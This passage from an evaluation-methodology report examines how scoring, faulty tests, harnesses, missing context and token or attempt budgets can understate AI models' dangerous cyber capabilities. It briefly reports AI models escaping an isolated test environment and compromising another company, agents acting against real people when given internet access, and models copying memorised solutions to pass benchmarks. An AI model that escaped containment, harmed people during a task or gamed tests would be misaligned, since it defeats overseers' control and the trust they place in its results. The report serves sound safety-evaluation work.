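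Independence is a strong assumption because a model may know one procedure thoroughly and another hardly at all, which concentrates its mistakes in a few items. If the model is still right on 90% of single statements, its score on whole items could be anywhere from 20%, if no item contains more than one mistake, to 90%, if every item with a mistake has all eight statements wrong. Raju and Netrapalli found that independent errors fitted their data poorly. Lawsen calculated that a model that is right on 99.99% of tokens would complete a 10,000-token move list without error only 37% of the time. That calculation also assumes independence, so it illustrates the problem better than it predicts scores.

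Marking human experts in the same way lowers their scores too, but the comparison can still be unfair. If an expert's mistakes are concentrated in topics he has never studied while the model's are scattered, the model will get fewer whole items right, even when both get 90% of the statements right. Evaluators can check for this by publishing results for single statements as well as whole items.

All-or-nothing marking does have the advantage of making guessing almost useless. Someone who tosses a coin for each of the eight statements gets half right on average, but gets all eight right only about once in 256 attempts. As with amalgamated questions, its fairness depends on whether the actor could notice and correct a mistake. If so, a model that gets seven of the eight statements right may be nearly as useful to the actor as one that gets them all.

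The same issue arises in tasks with several stages. Gekker and colleagues note that a model can do 90% of a procedure correctly, fail at the last step and score zero. They describe how Zhang and colleagues addressed this by using two scores for a set of hacking challenges. One counts only the challenges that the model completes alone. The other divides each challenge into subtasks and averages the success rate across them. The first score suits a threat in which the model acts autonomously, while the second is more useful when a person could do the last step, as in an inability argument about amateurs with an AI assistant.

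Partial credit is easy to add when an item consists of separate statements, because the evaluator can re-mark the existing answers. The threshold then has to change to allow for the points a model can earn by guessing. For a task with several stages, experts have to define the stages and write a check for each. Their division may also penalise a model that takes an unexpected route and skips a stage. Showing the model the list of subtasks gives it a hint, so some models that could not have planned the work themselves will pass.

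A correct answer in the wrong format can also score zero. Shojaee and colleagues avoided this by analysing only responses that followed the requested format. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately discarded badly formatted responses, because a model that makes a formatting error may also have reasoned incorrectly. An evaluator therefore can't assume that every rejected answer was right. A person or a second model can reread the rejected answers for their content, but this takes time, and a generous reader will sometimes give credit for an answer the model did not really reach. Asking the same questions in two formats gives a cleaner measure of how much the format affects the score.

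### Correct answers that automated tests reject

Automated tests can reject a correct answer even when its format is right. The best evidence comes from two widely used coding benchmarks. OpenAI audited both and uses coding results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, though neither benchmark directly tests for dangerous capabilities.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. The model receives the code and a report of a fault, and its repair must pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six experienced engineers. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flaws in the tests or the problem description that made them extremely hard or impossible to solve as written. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests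 required details that a correct repair did not need. One test required a function with a particular name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems make up about 16% of all 500, and there may be more among those that OpenAI did not audit. The best published score was then 80.9%, and these faulty problems could account for up to 16 of the 19 percentage points still missing. As models improve, they solve the sound problems first, so the faulty ones make up a growing share of their failures. An evaluator therefore has more reason to suspect the test when a strong model fails than when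 a weak one does.

At the same time, memorisation raised the scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's working included an option, memorised from the software's release notes, that the hidden tests required but the problem description did not mention. OpenAI also probed three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorised material, and all three could reproduce the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. The two errors push scores in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, because a model that has memorised the answers to an old coding problem may pass its faulty tests while an equally capable model that has never seen them fails.

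OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated them, and a researcher who reviewed the findings judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers also examined each task, and their review put the number at 249. The 30% estimate is rough because the engineers were more likely than the agents to call a task broken, and the filter may have missed some faulty tasks.

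Not all of these faults make a task harder. In 9.4% of the public tasks, the engineers thought the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. About a quarter of the tasks had a different main fault. If each of those faults had made its task impossible to pass, no model could have scored much above 75%, yet the best reached 80.3%. Some models must have passed faulty tasks, perhaps by guessing what the tests checked for or by knowing the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

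The quickest fix is to put every detail that the tests require into the instructions, but this gives away part of the solution, and sometimes the missing name or feature is a strong hint. Rewriting the tests to accept any repair that works is better but slower, since somebody has to think of the different ways a repair could be right. Tests that are too loose will pass incomplete work, but when the results are used to argue that a model lacks a capability, this causes only false alarms.

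Expert review is expensive and still misses faults. When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three engineers examined each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove tests of this kind. At least 80 or so of the final 500 problems were still faulty, and OpenAI found many of them only by examining the problems that a strong model kept failing. It now favours new, privately written tasks and, for some work, trained graders instead of automated tests. It concedes that this takes a lot of resources. Models are less likely to have memorised private tasks, but outsiders can't inspect those tasks for hurdles unless the developer gives them access.

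## Unfamiliar tools and missing context

A solvable task with fair marking can still understate a model's abilities if the software the model has to use hinders it. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. On the day OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for dangerous capabilities, but in a test that did, a gap of that size could easily determine whether a model passed the threshold.

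### Where a harness adds difficulty

A language model only produces text, so the harness must turn that text into actions. At each turn, the harness sends the model the task, a description of the tools and a record of earlier turns. The model writes a reply, and the harness finds the action in it, carries it out and adds the result to the record. Every step can go wrong. The model's reply may contain the right action in a form the harness can't read. The program it calls may be missing, or the test environment may block a website the task requires. The harness may cut off a long result before the line that matters, or drop an earlier discovery from the record.

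METR's elicitation guidelines list many such faults. Agent code may cut off the instructions, the prompt may describe a tool's syntax wrongly, or a website may block the model for behaving like a bot. The guidelines count these as spurious failures, which evaluators should fix or excuse. They class some other faults as tradeoffs, where a fix that helps with one task may hurt another. For example, a browsing tool may need special code for one website. Evaluators may leave such faults unfixed after a reasonable effort. But an attacker often has only one task and can adapt his tools to it, even if they then fail elsewhere. In an inability argument, evaluators should therefore fix these faults too.

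The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differ in how much of Astra's earlier work they keep available to it. Astra reasons privately before it replies. The Standard harness discards that reasoning after each move and keeps only the boards and the visible replies, where Astra can leave itself notes. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and condenses a long record instead of dropping the oldest turns.

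OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Without its past reasoning, the model had to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI's researchers turned on both memory features, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

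OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support OpenAI's explanation. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of private reasoning, including none. With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest level, 17.5% at the "low" level and 35.2% with no private reasoning. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the harness keeps. The scoring rule also widens the gap. Under the rule in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, a model that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline on a game level earns only a quarter of the credit. A model that forgets what it has learned and has to explore again therefore loses points even if it eventually wins.

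Losing earlier context does not always hurt a model's performance. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested a cheap reasoning model on short artificial episodes in which it saw a fact early on and needed it later. The model got all 200 episodes right when the harness kept the full record. When the harness dropped the early turns, the model still got all 200 right if it could look the fact up again, but only 15 if it couldn't, compared with about 20 expected from guessing. Cutting off a command's output is therefore a minor hurdle if the model can run the command again, but a serious one if the information appears only once or if the model worked it out for itself and no longer has the working.

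Lencevicius also tried to find out which memory feature matters most on ARC-AGI-3, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. The model averaged 9% with the Standard harness and 72% with the Provider Adapter. Replacing the dropped turns with a summary raised the Standard score to 63% without preserving any private reasoning. Deleting the one sentence in the prompt that invites the model to take notes then lowered it to 36%. These figures are rough, because they come from one run per game and harness, on games chosen for the large gap between harnesses. Two runs of the same game with the same harness scored 58% and 18%.

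ARC Prize treats Astra's two scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. Any developer who uses OpenAI's models can turn on these features. If ARC-AGI-3 were a proxy for an attack by such a user, the Standard harness would add extraneous difficulty, and the Provider Adapter score of 99.9% would be the relevant one.

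Scores are also comparable only if they come from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that TNW's own launch coverage, like that of many others, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. An evaluator who sets a danger threshold with one harness and tests the model with another makes the same mistake.

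### Removing a hurdle or supplying the skill

A better harness can also do part of the work that the evaluator wants to measure. In an extreme case, ARC Prize released a "harness" that needs no ability from the model and scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made.

Most harnesses do less than that. Researchers hired by ARC Prize built harnesses around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a hand-built strategy can make up for what a model lacks on some games, and that such results do not measure general intelligence. Later systems seem to work more broadly. The chipmaker NVIDIA says its general-purpose agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score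 to 100%, from a baseline of about 30% verified in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

ARC Prize has good reason to keep task-specific harnesses off its official leaderboard, but an attacker has no reason to avoid them. An evaluator arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability should ask whether the attacker could get a given tool, however much it helps the model. If so, testing without the tool adds extraneous difficulty, even if the tool supplies some of the skill being tested. If only a few specialists could build the tool, a pass with it does not show that the model would be as useful to an amateur.

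Sometimes the model can build the tool itself. ARC Prize also ran Astra in the harness from *PRO-LONG* (2026), which keeps a log of the game that the model can search with code. Astra wrote its own programs to read the board, model the game and search for moves. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for navigation and later added others for combat and for moving patrols. ARC Prize credits these results to the model and its tools together, since its human testers had no code interpreter. That difference matters when comparing the model with people, but it matters less when testing for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker would have a code interpreter.

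Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, asked frontier models to build a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3 and revise it twice. Across 27 such series, the results ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Scores improved more on the games the models used for development than on other games, and systems that people had steered showed that further improvement was possible. A single failed attempt by a model to build its own tools is therefore weak evidence that it can't.

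Adding tools can lower a model's score. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a Qwen model solved 31 of 100 puzzles in a simple loop but only 18 in a richer harness that it had not learned to use. After training in that harness, it solved 47 to 52, though part of the gain came from learning about the puzzles rather than the tools. An evaluator who adds a powerful but unfamiliar tool should check that the model does no worse with it. Models usually have the most practice with the interfaces of their own provider's products, which attackers can also obtain easily.

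### Two cases from security testing

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 high-school-level hacking challenges. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 challenges they used, or 29%. In December 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues) reported that a fairly simple agent built on OpenAI's models had solved 81 out of 85, or 95%.

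The models were different and so were the sets of challenges, so the gap between 29% and 95% does not measure the effect of the tools. But Turtayev and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in both the original harness and their own:

| Harness | Model that acts | Model that plans | Attempts allowed | Solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4o | none | 1 | 26 |
| Original | GPT-4o | none | 10 | 43 |
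| Improved | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 5 | 79 |
| Improved | GPT-4o | o1-preview | 5 | 81 |
| Improved | GPT-4o mini | o1-preview | 5 | 71 |

Newer models explain little of the improvement that Turtayev and colleagues achieved. The same model solved almost twice as many challenges in the improved harness, with half as many attempts. Using the newer o1-preview for planning added only two solved challenges. In the original harness, the older GPT-4 solved 40 challenges in single attempts, while GPT-4o solved 26. It is unknown how well Gemini 1.0 would have done in the improved harness.

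The original harness showed the model only its last five commands and 500 characters of each result. It also stopped after ten turns, and agents often found the flag too late to submit it. The improved harness kept the whole history, showed up to 3,500 characters of each result, included common security programs and allowed 30 turns. It also made the model reply in a fixed structure that the software could read reliably, and prompted it to reason before each action. Restoring the original way of reading commands reduced the number of challenges solved by 8, and removing the added programs reduced it by 3. Each reduction is small compared with the total gain, probably because a model with good tools can often work around a single bad one.

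One agent occasionally guessed flags that belonged to other challenges, so some of the challenges may have been in the training data. Memorised answers would raise scores in either harness, so they can't easily explain why the same model did so much better in one of them. Turtayev and colleagues also left out 12 challenges that needed unavailable internet resources and three others that needed vision or had a faulty flag. Counting all 15 as failures would have lowered the reported score from 95% to 81%, even though the agent's abilities would have been the same.

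*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger gain, but it is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines, in which an attacker has to get from one machine to another to reach a valuable target. The model had five attempts at each network. Using an ordinary command line, it reached at least one target in only 3 networks. With a software layer, also called Incalmo, it succeeded in 37. Instead of writing commands, the model chose among five high-level actions, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carried them out. The software also stored what the model had discovered and could suggest routes through the network.

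Command syntax was only part of the difficulty. In the command-line runs that Singer and colleagues analysed, the models carried out between 6% and 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly, but between 47% and 90% of everything they tried was irrelevant. Singer and colleagues also replaced the five high-level actions with 19 ready-made low-level ones, and all ten models tested then failed on all ten networks. In another experiment, a language model had to work out the commands behind all five high-level actions, with at most ten interactions for each task, and the system failed on all three networks. The system could still succeed when the language model took over only one of the actions, such as moving between machines. Incalmo's conventional programs apparently supplied expertise that these models lacked.

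An inability argument must still account for that expertise if the attacker can get it. Incalmo consists of about 8,000 lines of code. Before its release, a well-funded group could perhaps have written something similar, but the data analyst in the cyber template could not have. Once Singer and colleagues published the code, a developer could no longer cite the result of 3 out of 40 as evidence of safety, even though the model had not changed. People will keep building tools for a model after its release, so evaluators should allow for those likely to appear. METR similarly recommends measuring what a model could do with a plausible amount of later enhancement.

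Sonnet 4's failures show little about current models. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026, moved across systems and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company. The simulated networks also had no defenders and contained only known kinds of vulnerability, so success in them does not show that a model could attack a well-defended company.

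### Missing context

A model with excellent tools may still lack information that a real actor would have, such as the manual for an industrial control system, the results of earlier reconnaissance or a laboratory's notes on its own failed experiments. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues at METR, 2025) uses the term *context* for information that experienced employees use to complete a task but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. For example, a programmer who maintains a piece of software remembers its past bugs and knows where to look for a new one.

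To measure how much context helps, Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers and outside contractors took to resolve five recent issues in one of METR's internal software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one issue, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both produced acceptable work. On another, the maintainer needed 20 minutes, while the contractor spent 113 and produced a solution that needed changes before the project could use it. With a one-hour limit, both contractors would have failed, although the first had the programming skill the task required.

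Five issues are too few for a precise ratio, and the maintainers may also have been better programmers. Still, the gap suggests that a test can be much harder for an outsider than the same work is for an insider. Three models each attempted the second issue five times and scored zero every time. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the models were bad at programming or simply did not know the project. The success rates on these issues were consistent with METR's results on other tasks only when task length was measured by the contractors' time, so Kwa and colleagues suggest comparing models with people who have little context.

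When evaluators decide which failures to excuse, they need to distinguish missing context from a missing hint, which would have given away part of the solution. METR's guidelines count a failure as spurious if the model lacked a fact that would help with every task, such as the current date or how the tools work, and as a real limit of the model if the fact is specific to one task. The second rule is too strict when the actor would know the fact. A model that fails because nobody told it which database the company uses might still be useful to an employee who knows.

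Whether finding the context is part of the threat depends on what the actor already has. An evaluator may object to supplying it, because reconnaissance takes skill and a model that receives the results in its prompt has an easier job than one that must gather them. CSIS compares an actor's resources to a ladder that is partly built before AI adds anything, with rungs that may include expertise, money, access, tools and infrastructure. Information about the target can be another rung. The objection therefore fails for the insider in the example from Gekker and colleagues, who already knows the target.

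An outside attacker has to find the information that a test leaves out, but may not need the model's help to find it. A criminal group can do its own reconnaissance over several weeks, or buy the results, and then use the model only for the part it can't do itself. Withholding the information from the model is realistic if the actor could not get it without the model, as when an amateur does not know what to look for. It is also realistic for a model acting alone, which has to find everything that its training and surroundings do not provide.

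If a test expects the model to find information, that information has to exist somewhere in the test. In a real company, an intruder can read old emails, support tickets and internal manuals. A simulated network often contains none of these, because it can be built without them. It can be fair to expect the model to find a password that the designer has hidden in an old email. But if the password follows from a company policy that appears nowhere in the test, the model has to guess it, however skilled it is at reconnaissance, whereas a real intruder could have read the policy.

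Designers can build one proxy that supplies the context and another that tests whether the model can find it. Failure on the first is relevant to every actor who would need the model for the rest of the work, while failure on the second is relevant only to those who would also need it to gather the information. If the evaluator does not know what context the actor would have, supplying it is safer because at worst it causes false alarms.

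## Limits on time, tokens, attempts and feedback

A model with the right tools and information can still fail a test because the evaluator stops it too soon. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest *cyber range*, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped that model after 12 hours or 50 million tokens, at least half of its runs would have counted as failures, even though it would have been just as able to break into the network.

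A token cap can make a model look incapable of a task when it only needed more tokens. Suppose a run needs T tokens to succeed, the evaluator stops it at B tokens, and the actor in the threat task could pay for A. A failure shows only that T > B, but showing that the actor would also fail requires T > A. If T is between B and A, the evaluator records a failure even though the actor would have succeeded. Caps on hours, turns, money and attempts have the same effect, as does the limit on answer length in the Tower of Hanoi dispute.

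### What larger budgets reveal

AISI first measured the effect with Irregular, an AI security company. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes how they tested models on private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed earlier work so that long runs could continue. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The 8% is a share of the tasks, not a rise in the average success rate. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones. The average run at AISI cost about $10, and none cost more than $60, so many attackers could afford the larger budget.

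Larger token budgets also helped on cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) tested seven models on two of AISI's ranges and found gains of "up to 59%" when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The 59% must be relative. On the larger range, The Last Ones, which is a 32-step attack on a company network, a gain of 59 percentage points would be about 19 steps. The best of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged only 16 steps in total with 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 9.8 with 10 million, so the larger budget let it complete roughly 60% more steps, a gain of just under 20 percentage points.

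The broadest evidence comes from a sweep over seven benchmarks by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with ten attempts per task, half of them with feedback. They also reanalysed AISI's earlier results on 71 narrow hacking tasks and The Last Ones. This table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the usual published level, or above the top of the range where published budgets vary:

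| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

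These gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own scale. The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on software tasks are small partly because the highest published budgets are already generous. On the narrow hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to show how many tasks they could solve.

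AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, gives larger figures without stating whether they are relative gains or percentage points. It reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. The 22% is almost certainly relative, since McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only about 12 percentage points on those questions. The software figure is probably relative too, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm this.

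According to the same summary, token caps are most limiting on long tasks. Across 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens used in any successful run tended to rise with the time a skilled person would need, though with a lot of variation. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Many of the attacks that developers worry about would take a person weeks, so a cap that is generous for a short exercise may be far too low for a proxy of such an attack.

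### A cap that suits comparisons

AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens when it measures the trend in their hacking ability, although it knows that low caps understate what models can do. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports the trend as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes 80% of the time. The cap keeps results comparable with those of older models. It also keeps the tasks hard enough for AISI to calculate a horizon, since the newest models succeed too often without it. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and solved the other every time once AISI removed the cap.

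A token cap that lowers every model's score can still allow a valid comparison between models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, performed about as well as the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 million tokens. Raising the cap to 50 million did not change which models GLM-5.2 matched. But an argument that a model is incapable of a task depends on the model's score rather than its ranking. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. A developer who used the lower figure to argue that the model could not carry out a three-hour attack would have been wrong.

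Fixed caps can also distort comparisons, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. *CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for security work, argues for fixed, disclosed budgets when comparing models, and treats a developer's best result from several attempts as an upper bound suitable for risk decisions. In an argument that a model lacks a capability, however, that result is only a lower bound, because the model might do better with more attempts or tokens.

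Time limits also penalise slow models and slow servers. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of chip-layout tasks, GLM-5.3 Flash hit the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that longer time limits on TerminalBench removed nearly all timeout errors for most of the model-harness combinations it tested. The longer limits also closed most of the gap between harnesses, which suggests that the gap came more from speed than from ability. Some tasks remained unsolved even with the longer limits, and evaluators have more reason to count those failures against the model.

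### Repeated attempts

An actor who can try again needs the model to succeed only once. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. An evaluator who runs it five times has a 59% chance of seeing no success.

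The formula is misleading if attempts tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose a model always succeeds against one company in ten and never against the others. Its average success rate is 10%, but 20 attempts on one company are no better than one. McFadyen and colleagues found something similar when they compared one long run with ten short runs with the same total budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models solved 67.3% of the tasks in the long run and 70.1% in at least one of the short runs. If each short run had an independent one-in-three chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed 98% of the time. Most tasks were apparently either easy for a model or far too hard for it. Retries helped much more on Humanity's Last Exam, where the share solved rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. Evaluators should therefore estimate p and apply the formula separately for each task, because applying it to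 an average p exaggerates the benefit of retries.

Retries also matter less when failure has consequences. Suppose each failed attempt has probability d of ending the campaign, for instance because it alerts the defenders. Then the chance of ever succeeding is

p ÷ (p + d − pd),

even if the attacker would otherwise have unlimited attempts. With p = 10% and d = 50%, this is only 18%. A weapons maker with enough rare material for three attempts would have a 27% chance at the same p. In such cases a limit on attempts is a fair part of the proxy. But the attacker may be able to rehearse on a copy of the target's software, or move on to another company that has not seen the failed attack. A single-attempt rule is fair only if neither option is open to him.

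### Feedback within an attempt

Starting a new attempt discards everything the model has done, while feedback lets it correct a mistake and keep the rest. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the model gets each right 80% of the time. It completes the attack in about 11% of runs, and a second independent run raises the chance of at least one success to 20%. If the model instead sees an error message after each failed step and can repeat that step once, with the same chance of success, it completes 66% of runs. A test that allows many attempts but hides the error messages can therefore add a lot of extraneous difficulty.

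McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of very simple feedback. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition it was told whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and in the other it was told only that its answer had been saved. With feedback, the best submission on Humanity's Last Exam scored 25.2 percentage points higher than the first, compared with only 9.3 points higher without feedback. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 against 12.7) and not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks. Without feedback, over 90% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating an answer, not because it ran out of tokens, so a larger token budget would probably not have helped those runs much.

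Both conditions gave credit for any correct submission, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Someone using the model without an answer key would have to pick out the correct answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. The retry formula also assumes that the actor can recognise a success.

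The proxy should give the model the feedback the actor would get. A hacker can see whether his program crashes and whether he has gained access to the machine. Someone who follows a faulty laboratory protocol may see after a week that the cells have died, but not which step killed them. Withholding such signals makes the proxy harder than the threat task. Telling the model "wrong, try again" can make the proxy too easy, especially if there are few possible answers. McFadyen and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions for this reason.

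### Early stages that hide later skills

When a test has several stages, failure at an early stage prevents evaluators from seeing how well the model would do at later ones. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in the April 2026 evaluation, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, and AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

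The probability of completing such a range is the probability of reaching the industrial stage multiplied by the probability of finishing from there. If no run reaches that stage, the test gives no information about the second probability. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not prove that the earlier version already had the industrial skill. Still, anyone who took the April failure as a sign that such models were far from attacking industrial equipment would have been wrong within weeks.

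The IT stages are an extraneous hurdle if the actor already has access to the control system, just as outside scouting is for an insider. The actor may also use access someone else gained. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on the progress of another model that had already attacked the same system.

The remedy is to start some runs at a later stage and give the model the access and information that an attacker would have by then. AISI did this by accident on Zero Energy, where a configuration error let the models reach internal systems sooner than intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI now plans to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Counting completed steps is an easier but weaker remedy. It shows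 where a model stopped, but not whether it lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. Steps also differ greatly in how much work they take. In the best run that Folkerts and colleagues saw on The Last Ones, the model completed 22 of 32 steps, but these represented only about 6 of the 14 hours that they then estimated an expert would need for the whole attack.

Developers cannot be certain that a model that fails on a range would also fail on a real network, because a range can be harder in some ways even if it is easier in others. The ranges in the April evaluation were easier in important ways. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has stronger protections, but still nobody who responds to an attack. However, it also has no real users to deceive and none of the neglected old systems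 that many companies still run, and AISI tested the models with the internet off. A model that would have entered a real company through a careless employee may therefore fail on the range even though nobody is defending it.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which AISI gave agents internet access, as a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, agents used it to act against real people, and AISI then tightened its controls. Evaluators who base an inability argument on a test with restricted access have to allow for what an attacker could find online.

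RAND and AISI both want future tests to include active defenders, since models now beat many undefended ranges. Adding defenders will make a model's successes more informative. But when a test is used to argue that a model can't carry out an attack, the simulated defenders should be no better than those a real attacker would face, and many small organisations have no active defenders.

### Choosing a budget

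The evaluator should begin with what the actor could afford. The data analyst in the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues has up to $1,000 and several weeks. At the prices AISI gives, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so the analyst could pay for 11 such runs or one run of more than a billion tokens. If each run independently had a 10% chance of success, the analyst would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in 11 runs. The same run cost $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $1,000 would pay for 840 attempts. As prices fall, the same money buys more tokens, and a test that once matched the actor's means may no longer do so.

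If a model's results stop improving well before the actor's budget, the evaluator can stop there and save money. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, which they calculate by dividing the gain over the last doubling by log₁₀ 2. They call growth below one point weak. This is a strict standard with five runs on each of AISI's 71 narrow tasks, because two successes during the last doubling, out of 355 runs, are enough to exceed it.

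The evaluator can draw the curve by running the model once at the largest budget and working out where smaller caps would have stopped each run. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends this method for security agents because it compares the same runs at each budget. The method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller cap, which may be false if the prompt mentions the limit.

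Success rates can stay flat as the token budget grows even when the model is capable of more. On The Last Ones, the share of completed attacks would have stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens, and an evaluator who looked only at completed attacks might have stopped at 10 million. The number of completed steps was still rising, so evaluators should track partial progress as well. A curve can also flatten because turns are capped, because the harness loses track of earlier work, or because the model makes an early mistake and never recovers. On a log-investigation exercise, *Beyond Success Rate* found that extra budget often went to more searches after the agent had already missed the key clue. In that case a fresh attempt may help more than a longer one, so evaluators should try both.

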